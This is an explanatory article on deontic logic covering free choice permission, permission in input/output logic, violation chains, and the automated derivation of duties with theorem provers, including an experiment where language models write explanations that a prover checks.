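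One reply keeps SDL and rejects the principle, on the grounds that the free choice comes from the conversation and not from the meaning of the sentence. If you tell a neighbour "You may borrow the big crowbar or the small one", you are normally offering a choice. If you add "but I don't know which", you withdraw the offer without contradicting yourself. Listeners usually assume that a helpful speaker who knew only one crowbar was available would have said so. The same effect occurs when nobody is giving permission. "I can write a haiku or play the Moonlight Sonata" suggests that the speaker can do both, so the effect probably has little to do with norms. Von Wright once gave a similar reply, but by 1967 he no longer thought it entirely successful.

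Erik Stenius and David Makinson blamed the translation into logic. On their view, "You may smoke or drink" is short for "You may smoke and you may drink". Shortening it to "You may smoke and drink" would suggest doing both together, so English uses "or" instead. The right formula is therefore P p & P q, and no special principle is needed. Makinson admitted that this is disappointing for logicians, since it gives them no new system to study.

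Others have treated free choice as a separate kind of permission with its own operator, P꜀. The simplest definition makes P꜀(p ∨ q) true when P p and P q are both true in SDL. This fails because P p implies P(p ∨ q) in SDL, whatever q is. Let p be "you borrow a library book" and q "you steal it". If P p is true, the definition gives P꜀(p ∨ (p ∨ q)), which is equivalent to P꜀(p ∨ q), so you have a free choice between borrowing the book and stealing it.

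In one of the systems in von Wright's 1967 paper, p is permitted only if *every* world where p is true is permitted. The free choice principle is valid on this reading, because all the worlds where you work or relax are permitted exactly when all the worlds where you work and all those where you relax are permitted. But very few ordinary permissions could be true in this sense. In some of the worlds where you ask a stranger the way, you also steal his wallet, so you may ask him the way only if those worlds are permitted too.

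Applying permission to acts instead of propositions helps with part of the problem. Dynamic logic lets us say where an act leads, and the Stanford article describes a permission that holds if every way of performing the act ends in an acceptable state. If "α or β, whichever you choose" meets this condition, so do α and β separately. Stealing the wallet is a further act that comes after asking, so permission to ask does not extend to it. However, this permission is still very demanding. You would not be permitted to drive to work, because one way of driving there is to speed. We would have to describe the permitted act as driving to work within the speed limit.

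Hansson concludes that the mistake is to treat a free choice as a property of a single sentence, and he proposes to apply permission to a set of options. Suppose a restaurant lets you have a meal with meat or a meal without meat. "You have a meal with meat or a meal without meat" is logically equivalent to "you have a meal and pay, or you have a meal and don't pay". If equivalent sentences offered the same choice, you could eat for free. But the set {meal with meat, meal without meat} is different from the set {meal with payment, meal without payment}, even though the corresponding disjunctions are equivalent. On this account, the derivations in the wallet and library examples went wrong because they replaced the options on offer with others.

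### Three permissions from one code

In input/output logic, we can start from the permissions a code actually grants. Let N be the set of conditional obligations and M the set of explicit conditional permissions. We write (a, x) ∈ out(N) when x is in the output of N given a. Makinson and van der Torre define three kinds of permission to do x given a:

- **Negative:** (a, ¬x) ∉ out(N). The code does not forbid x given a.
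- **Static positive:** (a, x) ∈ out(N ∪ Q), where Q contains at most one permission from M. If we treat one explicit permission as if it were an obligation, the code requires x given a.
- **Dynamic positive:** (c, ¬z) ∈ out(N ∪ {(a, ¬x)}) for some (c, z) in M, where c is consistent. If we added a ban on x given a, the code would forbid something it explicitly permits.

Citizens and officials can use static permission to check whether the existing permissions cover a particular act. Explicit permissions are applied one at a time, because a permission to keep a dog and a permission to keep a cat don't add up to a permission to keep both. Dynamic permission is meant for legislators, who need to know which new bans would conflict with permissions already in the code. In their later overview, Makinson and van der Torre call the two kinds "forward" and "backward".

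We can compute all three for a small code about cottages, using simple-minded output. Let s be "the cottage is by the sea", f "there is a fence", w "there is a white fence" and p "there is a pond". The code has one obligation, (⊤, f → w), which means any fence must be white. It has one permission, (s, f), which means a cottage by the sea may have a fence.

| May the owner have ... | Pair | Negative | Static | Dynamic |
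|---|---|---|---|---|
| a white fence, by the sea? | (s, w) | yes | yes | yes |
| a white fence, location not given? | (⊤, w) | yes | no | yes |
| a pond, location not given? | (⊤, p) | yes | no | no |
| a fence but no white one, by the sea? | (s, f & ¬w) | no | no | no |

The permission to have a fence by the sea, together with the rule about colour, yields a static permission to have a white one there. If we don't know where the cottage is, the permission doesn't apply, so a white fence is no longer statically permitted. It is still dynamically permitted, because if the legislator banned white fences everywhere, owners by the sea could not have any fence, since other colours are already forbidden. No rule mentions ponds, so they are permitted only negatively, and the legislator could ban them without affecting any explicit permission.

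The definitions also behave differently when we add information. A static permission survives, so if a cottage by the sea may have a fence, a cottage by the sea and next to a road may have one too. A negative permission can be lost, because the extra information might trigger a prohibition. None of the three definitions validates the free choice principle. If a code explicitly permits you to work, you have a static permission to work or rob a bank, but it doesn't follow that you have a static permission to rob a bank.

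Exceptions cause more serious trouble. Suppose we add the general ban on fences, (⊤, ¬f), from Prakken and Sergot's regulations. The ban also applies by the sea, so it contradicts the seaside permission. To test for static permission there, we treat (s, f) as an obligation, and the output contains both f and ¬f. Everything is therefore statically permitted by the sea, including a red fence. Everything is also dynamically permitted everywhere, because the code already forbids something it explicitly permits, and this remains true whatever ban we add. Yet one of the main reasons for granting a permission is to create an exception to a ban. *A theory of permission based on the notion of derogation* (2010) proposes a major change to positive permission for such codes. Derogation is the legal term for a norm that limits or partly cancels another.

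### Granting a permission

It is harder to add a permission to a code than to add a prohibition. David Lewis explained why in 1979, using the set of all permitted courses of action. To add a prohibition, we remove from the set every course of action that breaks it. But if parents decide that their daughter may walk home from school alone, they don't permit every way of doing so. She still may not walk through private gardens or smash windows, so logic alone doesn't determine which courses of action to add to the set.

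We could use a betterness ranking to add only the best ones. Hansson's survey reports an objection from the linguist Robert van Rooij, which brings back the problem of free choice. If relaxing is better than working, the best ways to work or relax all involve relaxing, so permission to work or relax would not permit you to work.

A new prohibition can also conflict with an old permission, and legal systems often leave both in place. In one of Hansson's examples, the law lets employers hire and fire as they please, and parliament then gives employees a right not to suffer discrimination. Courts weigh the two rules case by case, and either may prevail. A legislator can use dynamic permission to identify when a new ban would conflict with an existing permission, but not to decide which should prevail.

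Some permissions depend on what another person does. You may enter someone's house only if they let you, but a tenant may stay in a flat until the landlord ends the lease with proper notice. Hansson calls the visitor's permission "grantable" and the tenant's "revocable". He also distinguishes the everyday sense of "permitted", in which you are free to refrain, from SDL's sense, in which a convict who must spend ten years in prison is also permitted to do so.

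Hansson concludes that we can reduce permissions to obligations only by leaving out important features of how norms work, and that permission should have a central place in deontic logic. He compares a code that has no rule about notice boards with one that explicitly permits people to express their opinions on them. People may post the same things under either code, but if somebody proposes a ban on anti-government statements, only the explicit permission gives them a legal defence against it.

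## How is conduct judged against a formal code?

A company that cites a permission in its defence wants a verdict on what it did. To see what a logic needs in order to reach one, we can use a short code for sellers:

1. Deliver the goods by Friday.
2. If you deliver late, refund a tenth of the price.
3. If you don't refund it, pay a penalty.
4. If the customer asked for a later date, you may deliver after Friday.

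| Seller | Customer asked for a later date? | On time? | Refund? | Penalty? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | no | yes | no | no | compliant |
| Ben | no | no | yes | no | violated and repaired |
| Carla | no | no | no | no | violated and unrepaired |
| David | yes | no | no | no | excused by an exception |

Two of these verdicts are harder to derive than they look. If we read the rules literally, Anna must pay a penalty under rule 3 because she gave no refund, and David must give a refund under rule 2 because he delivered late, even though rule 4 allowed him to be late.

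### Chains of duties and repairs

Governatori and Rotolo (2006), in *Logic of Violations*, combine a duty and its repairs into one norm. They write d ⊗ r to mean that d is obligatory and that, if d is not the case, r repairs the violation. If d is "you deliver by Friday", r is "you refund a tenth" and p is "you pay the penalty", the first three rules become the chain d ⊗ r ⊗ p.

The nearest classical formula to d ⊗ r is d ∨ (¬d → r), which is equivalent to d ∨ r. The order of d and r makes no difference to the truth of d ∨ r, so it is true of Anna and Ben in the same way. Under d ⊗ r, Ben's conduct is also acceptable, but the order makes it less ideal than Anna's.

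We can build the chain from the separate rules. If one norm requires something, and a second norm requires something else when the first is violated, we may attach the second requirement after the first. Rule 1 requires d and rule 2 requires r given ¬d, which yields d ⊗ r. Rule 3 requires p given ¬r, which extends the chain to d ⊗ r ⊗ p. If this chain replaces the separate rules, Anna owes no penalty, because the penalty is due only if both earlier duties have been violated.

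Other laws of the operator fit the same reading. Repeating a duty later in its own chain adds nothing, so d ⊗ r ⊗ d is equivalent to d ⊗ r. The chain d ⊗ ¬d is trivial because everyone satisfies "deliver by Friday, and if you don't, make up for it by not delivering by Friday."

Governatori and Rotolo conclude that a contrary-to-duty obligation is a special kind of exception that gives people a second, less ideal way to comply. This sounds wrong for serious offences, because a law against assault doesn't offer a choice between keeping the peace and going to prison. They add that the original duty stays in force after a violation, unlike a rule that an ordinary exception overrides. Governatori later accepted that some norms have this form even though the second duty doesn't legally make up for breaking the first. Whoever writes a chain therefore has to decide whether each step repairs the breach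 or only punishes it.

*A Reduction in Violation Logic* (Lang, 2020) translates a substantial fragment of this family of logics into classical modal logic, which can therefore do much of what the new operator does.

### Rules that give way

The chain doesn't yet explain David's verdict. For that we need *defeasible* rules, which work like Horty's defaults and give way to stronger rules.

With defeasible rules, we can reach all four verdicts in three steps:

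1. Find the rules whose conditions are met. The chain has no condition, so it applies to every seller. Rule 4 applies only to David.
2. Where two rules conflict, set the weaker one aside. Rule 4 is an exception to the duty to deliver by Friday, so David doesn't have that duty. The repairs belong to the same chain, so he owes no refund either.
3. Go along the remaining chain to the first thing the seller did. Anna fulfilled the first element, so she complied. Ben fulfilled the second, so he repaired a violation. Carla fulfilled none.

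A seller who refused the refund but paid the penalty would also have repaired the violation, one step further down the chain.

We could instead write the exception into the duty: "if the customer did not ask for a later date, deliver by Friday". When nobody knows whether the customer asked for a later date, the defeasible rule still applies because nothing defeats it, but the rewritten rule applies only once we establish that the customer did not ask.

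### A wrong verdict from temporal logic

Engineers already have good tools for checking sequences of events. Linear temporal logic can express that something is always true from now on, or true at some time, and programs called model checkers test whether a system's possible behaviour fits such statements. Many researchers have therefore used this logic to check business processes against regulations.

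Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, shows how this can go wrong. He invents a privacy act, modelled on Australian law, with three sections:

- Collecting personal information is forbidden without a court order.
- Destroying illegally collected personal information before accessing it makes up for the illegal collection.
- Collecting medical information is forbidden unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information.

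An organisation with no court order collects personal and medical information at the same time, then destroys the personal information unread. Destroying it repairs the violation of collecting it. But the organisation never had permission to collect personal information, so collecting the medical information was also illegal, and nothing has repaired that violation. Governatori put the case to about a dozen legal professionals, including high court judges and law professors, and all of them agreed.

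To write the act in temporal logic, we can read "forbidden" as "never happens". If "permitted" means "not forbidden", it becomes "happens at some time". The organisation did collect personal information at some time, so the formulas count that as permitted. The third section then permits it to collect medical information too. The ban on collecting medical information doesn't apply, because its condition is now that the organisation never collects personal information, which is false. All the formulas are true, so the organisation passes the check.

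Governatori claims only that this refutes one natural translation, not temporal logic as such. We could list every lawful course of events and write formulas to fit the list, but then people would have done the legal reasoning before the check began. He finds the same problem in SDL. A repaired violation leads to a situation that is still legal in a sense, so if "permitted" means "true in at least one legal situation", the violation itself counts as permitted.

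The problem therefore seems to be the definition of permission more than the treatment of time. A defender could use temporal logic for the events and add separate symbols for the permissions in force at each moment. That would avoid the wrong verdict, but it would require another theory to determine when those symbols apply.

### How a computer derives the duties

Most theorem provers, programs that search for proofs, work with classical logic. *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) describes how to use them for deontic logic by defining each deontic formula inside higher-order logic, a classical logic that can also express statements about functions and properties. A formula becomes a function that assigns "true" or "false" to each possible world, and the truth conditions of SDL or of Åqvist's system E define the operators. The prover Isabelle/HOL can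 then look for proofs, while a companion program looks for models in which a formula fails.

Input/output logic needs different methods because its norms are pairs, not formulas. Steen's *Goal-Directed Decision Procedures for Input/Output Logics* gives a procedure for each of the four kinds of output. To test whether x is obligatory under reusable output, the procedure applies the code in rounds. It returns yes as soon as x follows from the requirements collected so far, and no if a round adds no new norms. Anyone can try the procedures in a web browser.

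The procedure for basic output, which reasons by cases, misses some duties despite a published proof that it is complete. In the miners example, the basic output contains "block A or block B", but the procedure searches for norms whose requirements already follow in every case, finds none, and answers no.

*A Reduction of Input/Output Logics to SAT*, a later paper by the same author, handles this case correctly. It reduces every question to satisfiability tests, which check whether some assignment of truth values makes a set of formulas true together. A norm's condition follows from the facts exactly when the facts and the condition's negation cannot all be true together. For reasoning by cases, the method searches for groups of norms of which at least one must apply, and joins their requirements with "or".

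The accompanying program, *rio*, doesn't just answer yes or no about one proposed duty. It computes a finite list of formulas from which all the duties follow, so a user doesn't have to guess what to ask. The cost depends on the kind of output:

| Output | Tests needed for n norms, in the worst case |
|---|---|
| simple-minded | n |
| reusable | roughly n² |
| basic, basic reusable | exponentially many |
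| constrained | up to 2ⁿ sets of norms to check |

Only constrained output handles violations. In Carla's case, the program has to set aside the duties to deliver on time and to give a refund, since both are inconsistent with what she did. That leaves the penalty, which she now owes. Constrained output takes a lot of computation because the program may have to try every subset of the code. A code of three norms has only 8 subsets, but a code of forty has about a trillion. Better search methods may help in practice, but the paper reports no running times and leaves a proper evaluation for later, partly because there are few test problems. *rio* also doesn't yet handle permissions, so David's exception would have to go into the condition of rule 1.

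### Checking explanations written by language models

Farjami and colleagues measured running times in an experiment on whether the choice of logic affects how well a prover can check a language model's reasoning. They wrote or adapted 103 short cases, 47 of them about bioethics. Each has premises, a conclusion and an explanation linking them. In one case, a patient with a high fever is severely confused and refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The conclusion is that you ought to treat the patient, and the explanation is that the refusal doesn't express an autonomous decision.

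A language model translates the case into formulas, and Isabelle/HOL checks that the premises are consistent and tries to prove the conclusion. If the proof fails, the model gets the failed step and revises the explanation, up to three times. The researchers ran this with two older models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V1, and four logics: first-order logic (which has no built-in deontic operators), SDL, Åqvist's E, and Carmo and Jones's logic (which separates ideal from actual duties).

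| Logic | Valid explanations (GPT-4o / DeepSeek) | Average time when successful | Syntax errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| first-order logic | 40% / 43% | 104 s / 109 s | 3% / 4% |
| SDL | 78% / 77% | 59 s / 65 s | 2% / 8% |
| Åqvist's E | 51% / 60% | 65 s / 69 s | 13% / 17% |
| Carmo and Jones | 75% / 61% | 50 s / 60 s | 6% / 19% |

With GPT-4o, SDL beat Carmo and Jones's logic by only three cases out of 103. The ranking of the logics also changes with the subject. On the bioethics cases, GPT-4o succeeded 83 per cent of the time with Carmo and Jones's logic, 77 per cent with SDL and 13 per cent with first-order logic. On ten common-sense cases, first-order logic did best with both models.

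SDL could do so well despite its trouble with violations because the dataset mostly tests other things, such as how obligation relates to permission and how one moral reason can defeat another. A test made up of cases like Chisholm's might rank the logics differently.

Calling an explanation "valid" is also a weaker claim than it may seem, because the model may add whatever premise the proof needs. In the fever case, only Carmo and Jones's logic led to a valid explanation, and the model reached it by adding the premise that the obligation to provide life-saving treatment "takes precedence" when a refusal is not autonomous. This premise is reasonable, but it is most of what the explanation was supposed to establish. The prover confirms that the conclusion follows from the premise, but a person still has to decide whether to accept the premise. The researchers did not test whether people would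 find the revised explanations natural.

### Choosing without knowing all the facts

The methods so far take the facts as given, but an agent often has to act before it knows them. Engesser and Ciabattoni (2026), in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making*, let a norm's condition mention what an agent believes ("doxastic" means "about belief"). For example, if a driver has no idea whether a cyclist is to the right, the norm "don't move right if you can't rule out a cyclist" applies, but "don't move right if you believe a cyclist is there" does not.

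The logic stays simple because O and F apply only to single acts or facts and to other norms, not to combinations with "and", "or" or "not". "You ought to mail the letter or burn it" is therefore not a formula, so Ross's paradox can't arise. Norms can also be about other norms, as in "If drinking is forbidden, smoking ought to be forbidden", which the pairs of input/output logic don't allow. An act can be both obligatory and forbidden without making everything obligatory.

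Each norm has a weight, and the agent compares decisions by adding up the weights of the norms each one would violate. Suppose an autonomous car believes that an emergency vehicle is coming up behind it. It ought to move right to let the vehicle pass (weight 1), but must not move right if there is a cyclist on that side (weight 2). It doesn't know whether a cyclist is there.

| Decision | Cost if there is no cyclist | Cost if there is a cyclist | Worst case |
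|---|---|---|---|
| move right | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| don't move right | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The agent picks the decision with the best worst case, so the car doesn't move right. If there is no cyclist, this choice is wrong given all the facts but right given what the car believes. The rule ignores probabilities, so the car would make the same choice even if the chance of a cyclist were one in a million.

Engesser and Ciabattoni prove that the two perspectives agree if the agent's relevant beliefs are true and the norms' conditions mention only those beliefs. For example, we could tell the car to move right only if it believes an emergency vehicle is coming and has ruled out a cyclist. But if we rewrite the code this way, a car whose faulty sensor wrongly rules out a cyclist could move right without violating any norm.

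Weights also rank the sellers correctly. Ben violates one norm, and Carla violates that norm and others, so her total is higher whatever the weights are. David again needs his exception written into the condition, because only obligations and prohibitions carry weights.

When norms depend only on the agent's beliefs, a fast translation turns the choice into a MaxSAT problem, in which some formulas must be true, others carry a penalty if they are false, and a solver searches for the lowest total penalty. Engesser and Ciabattoni have not yet implemented or timed the translation.

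### What people still have to decide

Before any of these programs can run, someone has to choose a formal reading of the text. The seller's code sets no deadline for refunds, so it leaves open how long Carla can wait before her violation counts as unrepaired. It also leaves open whether a seller who pays the penalty still owes the refund. Someone also has to choose the logic. A prover will certify whatever follows in the chosen logic, even absurd duties like those Kjos-Hanssen derived from versions of Carmo and Jones's conditions.

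Someone also has to classify the facts. The program receives "delivered by Friday" as true or false, but people may disagree about whether leaving a parcel with a neighbour on Friday night counts as delivery, or whether a customer who wrote "no rush" asked for a later date.

If the rules conflict, someone may have to rank them too. In 2020 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court refused to follow a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union on a European Central Bank bond-buying programme. The paper on *rio* encodes the dispute as nine norms. With no ranking, the program's output is that the German court must follow the ruling if the ruling is methodically sound, but the dispute was about whether it was sound. If the user ranks the German court's view of sound method higher, the output is that the court must not follow the ruling, and reversing the ranking changes the output to say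 that it must.

Finally, the code itself may be bad. If a flood closed the roads on Friday, Carla would still get the worst of the four verdicts, since rule 4 covers only customers who asked for a later date. The programs would derive that verdict correctly, so anyone who thinks it unfair has to argue for changing the code.
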